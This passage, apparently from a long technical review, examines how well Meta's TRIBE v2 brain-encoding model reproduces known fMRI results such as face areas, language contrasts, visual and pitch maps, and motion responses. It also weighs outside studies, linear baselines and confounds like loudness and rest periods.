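The resulting maps show the four areas expected from decades of research: the fusiform face area for faces, the parahippocampal place area for places, the extrastriate body area for bodies and the visual word-form area for written characters. The Decoder reported that the model found the right regions "every time", which is fair for these four categories but gives little information about how closely the rest of each map matches.

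The volunteers saw the pictures on a different schedule from the model. In FaceBody, they saw 12 pictures of the same kind in a row, for half a second each. In Visu, they saw pictures in series of five, for a fifth of a second each. Showing similar pictures in a block lets the response build up until it stands out from the scanner noise. The model's output has no scanner noise, so single pictures are enough. But Meta therefore tested whether the model has a face area, but not whether it can predict what happens in the experiment the volunteers did. The original code and pictures are public, so anyone could run that test.

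### Speech, stories and sentences

For language, what the model received differed more from what the volunteers did. The table combines the accounts from Individual Brain Charting and d'Ascoli and colleagues.

| Contrast | What the volunteers did | What TRIBE v2 received | What the paper reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech against no speech in a film | Watched an eight-minute cut of a Hitchcock television episode | Clips from the Algonauts data | Auditory association cortex, and to a lesser degree the superior temporal sulcus and Broca's area |
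| Speech against natural sounds | Listened to short sounds | Short sounds, eight seconds apart | Same as above |
| Emotional against physical pain | Read stories for 12 seconds each, then rated the character's pain | Synthetic English speech and its transcript | Temporo-parietal junction and middle temporal gyrus |
| Sentences against word lists | Read ten words in four seconds, then judged whether a test word had been among them | Synthetic English speech and its transcript | More activity on the left, and in regions for meaning |
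| Complex against simple sentences | Same as above | Synthetic English speech and its transcript | More activity on the left, and in regions for grammar such as Broca's area |

The comparison between speech and natural sounds is the cleanest of the five, because the volunteers and the model both received sounds. It is also easy for the model, which takes the words in speech as a separate input that stays empty during birdsong or music. The model had learned from hours of films and stories which brain regions become active when that input contains words.

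The film contrast is the least strict test. d'Ascoli and colleagues couldn't download the Hitchcock episode, so they compared clips with and without speech from the Algonauts dataset, which is part of the Courtois NeuroMod recordings that Meta used for training. They don't say whether they avoided clips the model had trained on. If they didn't, the model had already learned how four people's brains responded to those scenes, so this wasn't a test on new material. The map's resemblance to one from other people watching another film would still show, mainly, that speech activates similar areas in both groups.

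For the other three contrasts, the volunteers read silently in French, their native language. Meta translated the text into English, converted it to speech and gave the model both the sound and the words. As a result, the model's predicted response to a ten-word sentence begins in the primary auditory cortex after three seconds and then spreads through the language network. d'Ascoli and colleagues present this sequence as the expected response, which it is for a listener. The IBC recordings can't confirm it, because the volunteers didn't hear the sentences.

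When both conditions are speech, subtracting one from the other cancels much of the response to sound. Some of it may remain, because a speech synthesiser probably gives a sentence a different melody from a list of unconnected words. The model could then predict a difference from the sound of the voice rather than the structure of the sentence. Meta could check this by giving the model only the timed words, since the model was trained on many examples with missing inputs.

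The volunteers' instructions matter more here than with the pictures. They had to remember the words for the question that followed, and ten unconnected words are harder to remember than a sentence. The measured difference between sentences and word lists may therefore partly reflect memory effort, which TRIBE v2 can't predict. If so, even a perfect prediction of the response to language alone wouldn't match the measured map.

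According to Individual Brain Charting, the task behind the pain contrast can locate both the regions people use to think about others' thoughts and feelings, and the "pain matrix", a set of regions linked to pain. d'Ascoli and colleagues at Meta name two regions for emotional pain but don't say whether the model also predicted more activity in the pain matrix for stories about physical pain.

The same reading task also allowed a stricter test of grammar. Some volunteers' trials used "jabberwocky", which keeps the grammar of a sentence but replaces its words with invented ones, and others used lists of invented words. The difference between these two depends much less on meaning than the difference between real sentences and word lists does. Meta reports no result for this comparison, perhaps because invented French words have no English translation.

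### How close is the match?

To compare the maps numerically, d'Ascoli and colleagues averaged each map within 360 parcels of the cortex, then plotted each parcel's predicted value against its measured value. A parcel contains about 57 vertices on average, so this tests the approximate location of the predicted activity, not its exact position.

For the visual experiments, the paper's text reports a "significant" correlation between predicted and measured maps but doesn't give its size or describe the test. For language, it reports "striking qualitative agreement" and names the matching regions. This is a weaker claim, because a few regions can match while much of the map doesn't.

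A correlation between the predicted and measured maps can be statistically significant but weak. If the 360 parcels were independent, a correlation of about 0.10 would be significant at the usual 5% level, though the predicted map would account for only 1% of the variation in the measured one. Neighbouring parcels tend to behave alike, so they contain less information than 360 independent ones. If they were equivalent to only 50 independent parcels, the threshold would be about 0.28, or 8% of the variation. Strawa, who tested the model on other well-known brain maps, used a stricter method called a spin test, which rotates a map to random positions on the cortex and counts how often the rotated versions match as well as the original.

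The paper also doesn't compare the measured maps from these experiments with one another, which would show how well they agree. Researchers could do this by correlating one volunteer's face map with the average map of the others, much as Meta did for films and stories. The paper doesn't report how the linear baseline performed on these experiments either, so readers can't tell from them whether TRIBE v2's transformer made any difference.

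Another problem is that the language maps probably resemble one another. Speech activates much of the same left temporal cortex as sentences, so a general map of the language network might correlate fairly well with several of the measured contrasts. To show that the model distinguishes between them, Meta would need to check that its predicted map for complex sentences matches the measured map for complex sentences better than the measured map for speech. Meta doesn't report this check. The picture results are more convincing on this point, because faces, places, bodies and characters each corresponded to a different area.

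### Two descriptions of one analysis

The paper is inconsistent about how Meta made the visual maps. The methods section describes the subtraction at five seconds, but the figure caption refers to a general linear model (GLM), which the methods section mentions only for the language experiments.

A GLM is the standard way to analyse such experiments. It constructs the expected response curve for each condition from the times its pictures appeared, then estimates how strongly each curve is present in the signal at every vertex. Dividing the difference between two conditions' estimates by its uncertainty gives a z-score, and the IBC maps consist of these scores.

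Both methods should find the most face-selective areas, but the rest of the map could look different. The GLM divides each estimated effect by its uncertainty, which varies across the brain. That uncertainty comes mostly from noise in a real scan, but in TRIBE v2's output it comes from the difference between the predicted curve and the textbook one. A z-score of 5 from the model therefore doesn't mean the same as one from a group of volunteers.

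According to the description of the language analysis, Meta combined the model's predicted brain responses with the standard curve for the delay in the blood signal. Taken literally, this would apply the delay twice, because the predictions already include it. This is probably a slip in the wording, because researchers normally apply the curve to the times when the stimuli appeared, and the standard software Meta used does so by default.

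The paper has other small errors. The methods section lists a task called Audio among the language experiments, but the figure caption lists ArchiSocial instead. The list that matches brain areas to parcels has nine areas but only eight parcels, and the missing one appears to be the parcel for written characters. The list also assigns the place area to parcel PH, although the atlas has separate parcels for the parahippocampal region, PHA1 to PHA3. These errors don't change a correlation over all 360 parcels, but they make it harder to check whether the named areas are the right ones.

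### Why the result still matters

Different groups of researchers discovered the brain's areas for faces and written words and its response to sentence structure, using experiments designed for each question. TRIBE v2 uses a single set of weights for all of them. Meta trained it on films, stories and video clips, and didn't adjust it for any of these experiments or their volunteers.

The picture results also rule out some simple explanations for the model's success with films. Faces in films usually appear with bodies, voices and movement. A model could predict activity in the face area fairly well from any of these, and testing it on more film wouldn't reveal the mistake. Photographs have no voices or movement, but the face area still stands out in the model's predictions, which suggests that the model learned to link this area to faces themselves. The result for written characters is perhaps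 more surprising, because films show far fewer words than faces.

The experiments are a useful addition to the tests on films and stories. A model can reach a good encoding score by relying on features that tend to occur together in films. A contrast between carefully chosen pictures can reveal whether it relies on the right ones.

### From known effects to new ones

A correlation between two maps doesn't depend on the size of the effect, and it stays the same if every predicted value is too low by the same amount. Suppose the measured contrast is 2 in the face area and 0 elsewhere, and the model predicts 0 in the face area and −2 elsewhere. The correlation is 1, even though the model predicts no preference for faces in the face area and a preference for other pictures everywhere else. D'Ascoli and colleagues find increased activity in the expected areas, so this extreme case doesn't apply,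 but they don't test whether the predicted effects are the right size.

The nine contrasts were also well known, so the researchers knew which brain areas to look for while choosing the timing of the pictures, when to read off the predicted activity and how to convert text to speech. They write that they replicated "some of these experiments", but don't explain how they chose them or say whether they tried others. This is a small concern for the pictures, since faces and places are obvious choices. It is a larger one for the language experiments, where there were many more contrasts and ways of running them to choose from.

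Meta wants researchers to use the model to test hypotheses "without the need for human subjects in every experiment". Researchers testing a new hypothesis don't know whether the effect exists, so they need to know how often the model predicts effects that don't. The nine contrasts don't measure this. They all have a known effect, so they can only measure how often the model finds real ones.

Suppose researchers test 100 new ideas on the model. Ten of the ideas are correct, and the model predicts an effect for nine of them. If it also predicts an effect for 5% of the 90 wrong ideas, about two thirds of its positive results will be right. If it predicts an effect for 30% of the wrong ideas, only a quarter of its positive results will be right.

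False alarms are a particular risk because the model's output has no random noise. In a real experiment, researchers check whether a difference is larger than noise alone would produce. TRIBE v2 predicts some difference at almost every vertex for almost any two sets of pictures, and nothing shows which differences are too small to matter. In the chart-reading study *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, for instance, the predicted direction matched in 11 of 14 brain areas, but some of the differences were close to zero.

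Researchers could set a threshold by repeatedly splitting one category, such as faces, into two random halves and measuring the difference the model predicts between them. The predicted difference between faces and houses would then have to be clearly larger than the differences between random halves.

Researchers could also use the IBC collection to test for false alarms on real data. In one task, volunteers watch moving dots whose direction turns either clockwise or anticlockwise, and the average brain should show little difference between the two. Other tasks compare coloured patterns with grey ones, or French speech with Finnish and with French played backwards. Researchers could choose a few dozen such contrasts before running the model, including some with large effects and some with almost none, and report every result.

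## What did outside tests find?

Researchers outside Meta found that TRIBE v2 correctly predicts which part of the brain responds to a kind of stimulus, such as movement, but doesn't reproduce the brain's maps of where something appears or how high a tone is. There is much less evidence on experiments that give volunteers a task, and most of it comes from one study of people reading charts.

### Checking for maps in the predicted brain

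Parts of the cortex form maps. In the early visual areas, neighbouring points respond to neighbouring parts of the scene, and in the primary auditory cortex they respond to similar pitches. It is also well established that MT+, a small area towards the back and side of the brain, responds more to moving things than to still ones.

d'Ascoli and colleagues' experiments with pictures and sentences didn't cover any of these. Strawa tested all three in November 2026, comparing the model's predictions with published atlases of the human brain. He wrote down what he expected before running the model. Because Meta averages the video features over the whole picture, he expected no map of direction, such as left or right of centre. He expected a partial map of distance from the centre, since a larger ring changes even the averaged features, and a response to motion in MT+. He left the question of pitch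 open.

Finding no map means little unless the analysis would have detected one, so Strawa also ran it on two versions of a simple stand-in for TRIBE v2. One version contained planted maps, and the other responded only to overall properties, such as how much of the picture was filled or whether there was any sound.

| Test | Stand-in with maps | Stand-in without maps | TRIBE v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
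| Stronger response to the opposite side of the picture (d) | 2.73 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Match with the human map of direction (correlation) | 0.997 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Match with the human map of distance (correlation) | 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.12 | −0.13 |
| Spread of preferred pitches (octaves) | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.14 |
| Stronger response to motion in MT+ (d) | 3.95 | 3.90 | 4.31 |

*d is the difference between two average responses, relative to how much the responses vary. Both stand-ins had a planted motion response.*

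### Left, right and around the clock

The simplest visual test shows a flickering checkerboard in one half of the picture, which should mainly activate the opposite hemisphere. TRIBE v2 predicted almost no difference between the two sides (d = 0.05). In Strawa's spin test, about a quarter of the randomly rotated maps did at least as well (p = 0.24).

To map direction in more detail, he used a wedge that turns around the centre like a clock hand. Each point in a real visual cortex responds when the wedge passes over its part of the scene, so the timing of the response shows which part it covers. The directions he calculated from TRIBE v2's predictions had no relation to the human map. Changing the width of the wedge or removing the soundtrack did not change this result.

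The most likely cause is that the model averages the video features, as d'Ascoli and colleagues had anticipated. Differences between people can't explain the missing left-right effect, because almost everyone's brain shows it. However, Strawa didn't change the model to test this explanation, and keeping the features' positions might not be enough. People move their eyes while watching a film, so something on the left of the screen isn't always to the left of where they are looking. A model would also need gaze data to learn a precise map from such recordings.

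The model may distinguish some opposite positions of the wedge, even though its responses aren't arranged as they are in a human brain. A wedge pointing up has the same orientation as one pointing down, so a region that responded only to orientation would respond twice per turn. But about 74% of the predicted rhythm that Strawa measured came once per turn, compared with 60% in the stand-in with maps and 48% in the one without.

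### The unsettled map of distance

Strawa tested for a map of distance from the centre by using a ring that grows from the centre of the picture towards the edge. With the original ring, the predicted map didn't match the human one. He then redrew the ring in three ways, and each version gave a positive, statistically significant correlation with the human map. The correlation was 0.47 when he kept the ring's area constant, and 0.44 and 0.76 when he changed the assumed size of the picture in the viewer's field of vision.

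A true map of distance shouldn't appear or disappear depending on how the ring is drawn. Strawa therefore thinks the model is responding to some overall property of the picture that changes with the ring. That property can't be area alone, because the match remained when the area was constant. Other candidates are the ring's width, the size of its checks and its closeness to the edge.

It is still odd that a response to overall properties would line up with the human map. The model may have learned a link from films. Wide shots of landscapes fill the edges of a viewer's vision, so they may activate the parts of the visual cortex that handle those edges. A large ring could then produce a similar prediction if its averaged features resembled those of a wide shot. Nobody has tested this, and a weak but real map of distance is also possible.

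### Nearly the same pitch everywhere

Strawa tested the predicted auditory cortex with tones that rose and fell over five octaves, from 175 hertz to 5.6 kilohertz. It responded strongly to the tones, but nearly all of it responded most to those near 1.2 kilohertz. The middle half of the preferred pitches covered only 0.14 octaves, less than two semitones. Preferred pitch also showed no gradient from low to high along the primary auditory cortex.

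People hear some pitches as louder than others even when the sounds are equally strong. This difference could have hidden a map, but the result was the same when Strawa adjusted the tones to sound equally loud.

This failure has no established explanation. Averaging the picture doesn't affect sound, and Meta doesn't average the audio features over pitch in the same way. Strawa suggests that the model may not have learned to separate pure tones because its training recordings were mostly speech and film sound. The cause could also be the sound encoder's features or the way the later layers combine them.

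The model's map has only about 45 vertices in the primary auditory cortex, which makes the test harder. This coarse resolution is probably not the main cause, because the analysis recovered the planted map. Differences between people could also blur a pitch map in the average brain. Meta could check this by testing the personal maps of the 25 training participants with the same tones. If those maps separated high tones from low ones, that would mean averaging loses the pitch information.

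The predicted responses to tones also peaked two to three seconds later than expected from the model's built-in five-second shift. Anyone using the predicted response to a sound at a single time point should first check when it peaks.

### Motion in the right place

The motion test compared dots moving towards or away from the centre with dots that stayed still. Strawa took the 1% of vertices with the strongest preference for motion, about 205, and found that 22% of them, about 45, lay in MT+. Only one would be expected there by chance. MT+ has about 86 vertices, so the highest possible share was 42%.

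The videos had a silent soundtrack. When Strawa removed it, the share in MT+ fell from 22% to 10.7%, and d fell from 4.31 to 3.25. The result is still far above chance, but the model's predictions evidently depend on whether a silent soundtrack is present, even though a viewer would hear no difference. Researchers should run silent material with and without the soundtrack and report whether the result changes.

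In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) searched for the picture that the model predicted would most activate a chosen brain area. They adjusted each picture in 3,000 small steps to raise the predicted response in that area relative to the rest of the cortex. They ran the search five times for each of seven areas.

For V1, the first visual area of the cortex, the search produced dense fields of small edges. For V4, further along the visual pathway, it produced curves at two to three times that scale. The pictures for MT, the core of MT+, had streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, even though the search could use only still images. The pictures for the face area had eyes, noses and mouths. Those for the place area were less convincing, because their line patterns didn't look like places.

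These pictures match what neuroscientists know about most of the areas, and they help interpret the failed visual maps. The model has learned that V1 responds to edges, but not which part of V1 responds to an edge on the left. The study has no human recordings, so it can't show that the pictures would activate a real brain in the same way. The model predicted a response to the best face picture about four times as strong as to a face photograph. Bladon and Bent attribute this to the search finding patterns that exploit the model. They also replaced one of the five face pictures in their main figure with the clearest face they had produced, which makes the method look somewhat more reliable than it was.

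### Fourteen differences between charts

*Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* compares TRIBE v2's predictions with published results from 20 volunteers. For the original study, Walden and colleagues (2018) scanned people reading bubble charts, which show each data point as a separate circle, and surface charts, which show the data as a three-dimensional landscape. The team thought surface charts might be easier to process because human vision evolved to handle terrain.

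Erfan Nasirzadeh Orang and Zack While obtained the original charts, 60 pairs in colour and 60 in grey, each made up of a bubble chart and a matching surface chart. They turned each chart into a three-second silent video, as Benchetrit and colleagues had done with photographs. For each pair, they subtracted the predicted response to the bubble chart from the predicted response to the surface chart, then averaged the differences. The original study had found a difference in 14 of the volunteers' cortical areas, and they checked whether the model predicted a difference in the same direction in each one.

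The direction was right in 11 of the 14. If each were an independent coin toss, the probability of at least 11 correct would be:

(364 + 91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ = 470 / 16,384 ≈ 0.029

The four numbers at the top count the ways to get exactly 11, 12, 13 or 14 right. But the areas aren't independent, because some appear in both the colour and the grey results, and others are neighbours or the left and right versions of the same region. If the 14 results were equivalent to only seven independent ones, a similar success rate would mean five or six correct out of seven. The probability of getting at least five right by chance is 23%, and the probability of getting at least six right is 6%.

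For comparison, always guessing "surface" would be right for eight of the 14 areas, because the volunteers responded more strongly to surface charts in those eight.

| Areas | TRIBE v2 | Always guessing "surface" |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Other | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| All | 11 of 14 | 8 of 14 |

Nasirzadeh Orang and While conclude that the agreement was concentrated in visual regions. The counts alone are weak evidence for this, because if the model's three mistakes had been spread at random over the 14 areas, there would still have been a 38% chance that at most one fell in the visual areas. The sizes of the predictions fit the conclusion better, because the largest differences were in visual areas and those in the frontal lobe were close to zero. The model also correctly predicted a stronger response to bubble charts in two visual areas, which the simple rule would have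 missed.

The study's confidence intervals are narrow. For the left middle frontal gyrus, for example, the predicted difference for the colour charts was −0.011, with an interval from −0.012 to −0.010. This shows that the model made nearly the same prediction across the 60 pairs, but not that the prediction was right. Like Meta's nine contrasts, the comparison also can't measure false alarms, because it covers only areas where the volunteers showed an effect.

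### What the model wasn't asked

The volunteers had to answer a multiple-choice question about each chart, but TRIBE v2 received only the picture. Nasirzadeh Orang and While suggest that this difference may partly explain the poorer agreement in the frontal lobe, which people use to hold information in mind and choose an answer. Giving the model the question as speech would have simulated hearing it, but the volunteers read it.

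They doubt that the missing question explains the mistake in the left superior parietal lobule, an area involved in spatial attention. The volunteers responded more strongly there to the coloured bubble charts, but the model predicted the opposite. It also predicted a stronger response to the grey surface charts, for which the original study reported no difference in that area.

The missing question could still be part of the reason. To answer a question about a bubble chart, people may have to move their attention from circle to circle, which they have less reason to do without a question. The model's poor handling of position could also contribute, since finding the right circle depends on where it is. Scanning people who look at the same charts without a question would help separate these explanations. If their responses matched the model's predictions, the missing question would be the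 likely cause.

Each coloured surface condition also needed two charts side by side, because a surface chart can show less information than a bubble chart. The model resizes every picture to the same shape, so it squeezes the double charts differently from the single ones. The grey charts didn't have this problem, and the model got four of their five areas right.

### Speech and music

*RABBiT* also compares TRIBE v2 with measured brain activity, but for new people rather than new tasks. Moussa and Toneva's model is about 80 times smaller than TRIBE v2 and uses only sound. On English stories, it predicted the group average better than TRIBE v2 in the auditory cortex and the language regions of the temporal lobe. The two models did about equally well in the frontal language regions, and TRIBE v2 did better in one area, around the precuneus, towards the back of the brain's midline.

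The smaller model did substantially better on the two recordings for which the paper gives figures. Its correlation across the language regions was higher by 0.10 for one story and 0.12 for a section of *The Little Prince*. So a model trained only on people watching *Friends* can beat TRIBE v2 at predicting responses to spoken stories, even though TRIBE v2's training data included such stories.

Some details of the comparison may have put TRIBE v2 at a disadvantage. Moussa and Toneva gave it sound in pieces of about 62 seconds, although Meta had trained it on 100-second pieces. They also left its five-second shift unchanged. If its predictions for speech are as late as Strawa found for tones, the delay would lower its score most in the auditory cortex. Moving the alignment by one brain image in either direction still left a gap of at least 0.095 in both recordings, so a small timing error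 is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Less evidence is available for music. *Neurological Plausibility of AI-Generated Music for Commercial Environments* (2026) compares the model's predictions for AI-generated tracks, from slow ambient music to fast electronic pop. It includes no brain recordings from listeners, so it can't show whether the predictions are right. The missing pitch map is a reason for caution, because melody and harmony depend on pitch. The model might still predict responses to rhythm, loudness or the overall character of a track.

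### Predicting what people remember or replay

Other researchers have tested whether the predicted brain activity can forecast behaviour. *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior* (Rodrigues, 2026) used it to estimate how well people would remember short video clips. Rodrigues trained one simple model on TRIBE v2's predictions and another on the output of V-JEPA 2, the video encoder in TRIBE v2, then compared each model's ranking of the clips with real memory scores.

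| Clips | Correlation using predicted brain activity | Correlation using the video encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 499 from Memento10k | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| 820 from VideoMem | 0.415 | 0.368 |

Rodrigues had planned the analysis around the hypothesis that the brain predictions would score at least 0.02 higher on Memento10k, but they scored 0.05 lower. Their advantage on VideoMem held up in several checks, including ten ways of dividing the clips for training and testing. But when he trained on VideoMem and tested on Memento10k, the brain predictions reached only 0.139, compared with 0.450 for the video encoder. Predicted brain activity can therefore carry useful information about memory, but it isn't dependably better than the video features used to predict it.

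The results for online engagement are more negative. In *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, Barada Sahu and Shivesh Pandey tested whether stronger predicted activity marks the moments that viewers watch again. For the first minute of 48 popular videos, they compared the overall strength of the predicted response with YouTube's record of the most replayed moments. After they allowed for position in the video, the average correlation was 0.058, not significantly different from zero. The loudness of the soundtrack had a similar correlation with replays, 0.040.

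A more flexible analysis reached a correlation of 0.47, but Sahu and Pandey got the same figure without the brain predictions, by assuming that each video had the average replay pattern of the others. Viewers tend to replay similar parts of many videos, such as the opening, and the analysis had learned that pattern.

These studies don't directly test whether the brain predictions are accurate. Someone may replay a moment because they missed a word or want to copy a recipe, so even a perfect prediction of the average brain response might not show which moments people replay. Sahu and Pandey also used only the predictions for the cortex. These leave out the nucleus accumbens, a reward area deep in the brain that earlier studies relied on heavily to forecast people's choices from real scans.

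## How much of the transfer comes from the AI models it is built on?

A large part of the transfer probably comes from the AI models, though nobody has published the figures needed to say how much. These frozen encoders can turn any film or story into numbers, including one that nobody has watched or heard in a scanner. To predict the average response of new people, TRIBE v2 may need little more than a map from those numbers to activity in an average cortex, in which case its transformer matters less than Meta suggests. Much simpler numbers, such as the loudness of the soundtrack, might also predict some of the activity that the encoders' numbers predict.

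### Replacing the transformer with a filter

d'Ascoli and colleagues built their linear baseline to measure what the transformer adds. It receives the same features, but a linear filter takes the transformer's place. The filter spans nine time steps, offset by the usual five seconds. If x_d(t) is the value of feature d at time t, the prediction for vertex v is in effect:

prediction(v, t) = Σₖ Σ_d W(k, d, v) × x_d(t − k) + b(v)

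Here k runs over the nine delays. The baseline's three linear steps (compressing the features, filtering them and mapping them to the cortex) are equivalent to a single linear step, so effects can only add up. If a scream and a close-up of a face each raise the prediction by 0.2, the two together always raise it by 0.4. The transformer can predict a response to the combination that differs from this sum.

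TRIBE v2 scored significantly higher than the baseline on all four training datasets. For new people, the paper shows both models' scores on speech and video, but only in a bar chart without numbers. The ratio of the two models' scores would be the most direct measure of how much transfers without the transformer, and Meta could publish it from results it already has.

The abstract's "several-fold improvements in accuracy" is not that ratio, because the paper gives a multiple over a linear model only for the fine-tuned TRIBE v2.

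Even an exact ratio would be hard to interpret, because the two models differ in more than linearity. The transformer can use 100 seconds of film, including film from after the moment it is predicting, which *NeuroWorld* (2026) criticises as "future leakage". A linear filter with a longer window might close part of the gap. Meta also trained without additional regularisation, the penalty on large weights that standard linear encoding models depend on. Zhao and colleagues found that the accuracy of their linear models was sensitive to this penalty, so a better-tuned baseline might score higher.

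Other comparisons suggest that simple maps from AI features to brain activity can achieve much of the accuracy of more complex ones. The first version of TRIBE kept about three quarters of its score without the transformer. The fourth-placed entry in the Algonauts contest, described in *Predicting Brain Responses To Natural Movies With Multimodal LLMs* (2025), used pretrained features with a much simpler network and scored 0.2085, against 0.2146 for Meta. It also averaged many models, so the small difference doesn't isolate the effect of the network. Both comparisons tested models on people whose data they had trained on.

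For new people, the best evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who trained several networks from scratch on the same frozen features. One was the network from *MIRAGE* (Gocke, AlKhamissi and Schrimpf, 2026), which introduced a rival whole-brain model. On Human Connectome Project (HCP) viewers left out of training, this network scored within about 1% of a plain linear model. On the other two datasets, it scored clearly higher than the linear model.

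Learning from several people at once doesn't depend on the transformer either. D'Ascoli and colleagues report that their linear baseline also improved when they trained it on many people together.

### Could raw pixels do the job?

Zhao and colleagues also tested the features by replacing V-JEPA 2's output with raw pixels. On HCP, the pretrained features scored 35% higher than pixels with the linear model and 13% higher with the TRIBE v2 network.

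The new viewers had watched the same clips as the people in training, so that result doesn't show that the video encoder hardly matters. A model can do well on familiar clips by recognising them and repeating the average response of the earlier viewers, and pixels are good enough for that. Pretrained features helped most on the Algonauts recordings, which have 63 hours of different material and would be much harder to memorise. There the MIRAGE network gained 0.084 in correlation over pixels, compared with 0.007 on HCP, although about 90% of the Algonauts material was still familiar. Meta's own zero-shot test, with new people and new films, should depend more on the encoders than any of these tests, but nobody has run it with pixels.

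For speech, adapting the encoder matters more than making it bigger. Moussa and Toneva adapted RABBiT's speech encoder to brain recordings, using about 1.2 million additional weights. Without this adaptation, the model's zero-shot score fell to about 60% of its original value. Replacing the encoder with one more than three times as large made almost no difference. Antonello and colleagues (2023) likewise found only modest gains from size in linear models of brain responses to stories. Replacing a language model of 125 million weights with one of 30 billion improved predictions by about 15%.

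TRIBE v2 leaves its encoders frozen, which may be one reason why RABBiT beats it in the auditory cortex.

Some evidence also suggests that TRIBE v2's predictions contain more than a compressed copy of the video features. When Rodrigues trained his memory models on Memento10k and tested them on VideoMem, the models using predicted brain activity reached a correlation of 0.377. Those using video features reached at most 0.325, even after he tuned the penalty or compressed the features. But his video features had 1,024 numbers per clip, while d'Ascoli and colleagues list 1,280 for theirs, so he may have used a smaller version of the encoder. TRIBE v2 also combines several of the encoder's layers. Some of the gap in correlation could come from these differences in the video features rather than from training on brain data.

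### Pictures, sound and words separately

To see what each input contributes, d'Ascoli and colleagues retrained TRIBE v2 on one input at a time, using the four people in the Algonauts recordings. Video gave the highest average score, followed by sound and then text. Each was best in different places:

| Input | Where it predicted best |
|---|---|
| Video | Occipital and parietal lobes |
| Sound | Around the auditory cortex |
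| Text | Language areas and large parts of the prefrontal lobe |

Combining all three inputs raised the score by up to 50% over the best single one. The largest gains were around the junction of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes, with smaller ones in the prefrontal lobe. The paper concludes that the model "effectively captures interactions between modalities".

A gain of 50% doesn't require any interaction between the inputs. A region might contain some cells that respond to pictures and others that respond to sound. Suppose its signal is the sum of one part that follows the picture, one part that follows the sound, and noise. If the first two parts are independent and equally large, a model that predicts both will have a correlation √2 times as high as a model that predicts only one, a gain of 41%. With a third such part for the words, a model that predicts all three would have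 a gain of 73% over a model that predicts only one. To show an interaction, Meta would have to compare the full model with the sum of three separate predictions, one for each input.

The deeper brain structures in the same analysis include the lateral ventricles, which are filled with fluid and have no nerve cells. Yet d'Ascoli and colleagues report that text and sound together predict the signal in parts of them. The map doesn't show how strong these predictions are, because the researchers adjusted its colours for readability. The signal could come from neighbouring tissue, or from movements of blood and fluid that follow the film. So a predictable signal at one point in the scan doesn't prove that nerve cells there respond to the film.

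The three encoders may also limit the model because each processes its input separately. According to the project page of EPFL's *MIRAGE*, features from a single AI model that handles pictures, sound and language together predicted brain activity consistently better than features combined from separate models.

### More hours from the same four people

If the encoders did all the work, a small amount of brain data would be enough to fit the map, and more would hardly help. Instead, d'Ascoli and colleagues found that TRIBE v2's score on the Algonauts recordings kept rising with the logarithm of the training hours per person:

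score = a + b × log₂(hours)

Each doubling of the hours adds the same amount, b. The current total is about 67 hours per person, so the next gain of b would take another 67 hours and the one after that another 134. The paper reports no plateau and suggests that "the ceiling for predicting human brain activity is yet to be reached".

But the rise doesn't show that the transformer is necessary, because Antonello and colleagues found a similar logarithmic rise with linear models. Each person's map has millions of weights, and estimating them from noisy scans takes a lot of data even if the features are already good.

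d'Ascoli and colleagues also measured the rise on the people who supplied the extra hours. Some of what the model learns from a person's 60th hour may be peculiar to that person and useless for anyone else. For zero-shot prediction, it would be more useful to know how the score for new people changes as the number of training participants grows, and the paper doesn't report this.

The closest result, from *RABBiT*, is discouraging. Moussa and Toneva had trained their model on six people watching *Friends*. They added about 63 hours of recordings from six people listening to stories from The Moth. The model's average score on four new spoken stories fell from 0.117 to 0.108, even though the added recordings should have prepared it well for them. The combined model did as well as before on *Friends*, so the drop was not due to too little training. Moussa and Toneva suspect that differences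 between the datasets caused the drop.

### Loudness, cuts and pauses

The encoders' features also reflect simple properties of the stimulus, such as loudness, speech rate, brightness and cuts between shots, all of which can change brain activity. A map that relied only on these properties would still transfer to new people, because almost everyone's auditory cortex responds to a loud noise.

The simplest such property is whether anything is playing. In the HCP sessions, 20 seconds of rest separate the clips, or about six minutes over 18 presentations. Meta lists about 61 minutes of scans per viewer, while Zhao and colleagues count 49 minutes of film, excluding repeats. Repeated clips account for only part of the difference, so Meta probably kept the rest periods in. Meta doesn't say in the paper whether those periods count towards the score.

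They could matter a good deal. Let the average response in a region vary with a standard deviation of 1 while the film plays, and let it drop by D when the film stops. If the film is off for a tenth of the time, a predictor that registers only "on" or "off" has a correlation with the response of:

√[ 0.09 D² / (1 + 0.09 D²) ]

(The 0.09 is 0.1 × 0.9, the variance of an on-off signal that is off a tenth of the time.) This gives 0.29 for a D of 1 and 0.51 for a D of 2. Many regions respond less to the start and end of a clip than the visual and auditory cortex do, so an on-off predictor would score much lower across the whole brain. But part of TRIBE v2's score of about 0.4 on HCP could come from the pauses. Scoring only the time when clips are playing, as Zhao and colleagues did, would remove the problem.

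Hadidi and colleagues (2025) compared many models and brain datasets and found that two simple properties, the rate of words and the position of each word in the text, predicted brain activity about as well as trained language models did. These properties fully explained the success of language models with random weights. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) describes how this can happen. If brain activity ramps up as people read, a language model that tracks word positions can predict the ramp without representing what the words mean.

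Hadidi and colleagues also criticised the common practice of shuffling time points before splitting them into training and test data. Brain signals change slowly, so shuffling gives each test point nearly identical neighbours in the training data. Meta avoids this by testing TRIBE v2 on whole films and stories kept out of training. Removing slow drifts also deals with ramps that last a whole session, but not with ramps inside a sentence or the effect of speech rate.

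*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) recommends reporting separately whether a model predicts new data, whether it beats simple nuisance properties and whether it beats matched controls. The TRIBE v2 paper covers the first of these thoroughly and the others only in part:

| Check | What it tests | In the TRIBE v2 paper? |
|---|---|---|
| New films and stories | Whether the model has memorised the material | Yes |
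| Comparison with chance | Whether there is any relation to the measured signal | Yes, for training participants |
| Removal of slow drifts | Whether drifts raise the score | Yes |
| Linear model with the same features | What the transformer adds | Yes, without numbers for new people |
| One input at a time | What each encoder adds | Yes, for four training participants |
| Only loudness, speech rate, cuts and brightness | What simple properties explain | No |
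| Word timing with the wrong words | Whether the content of the words matters | No |
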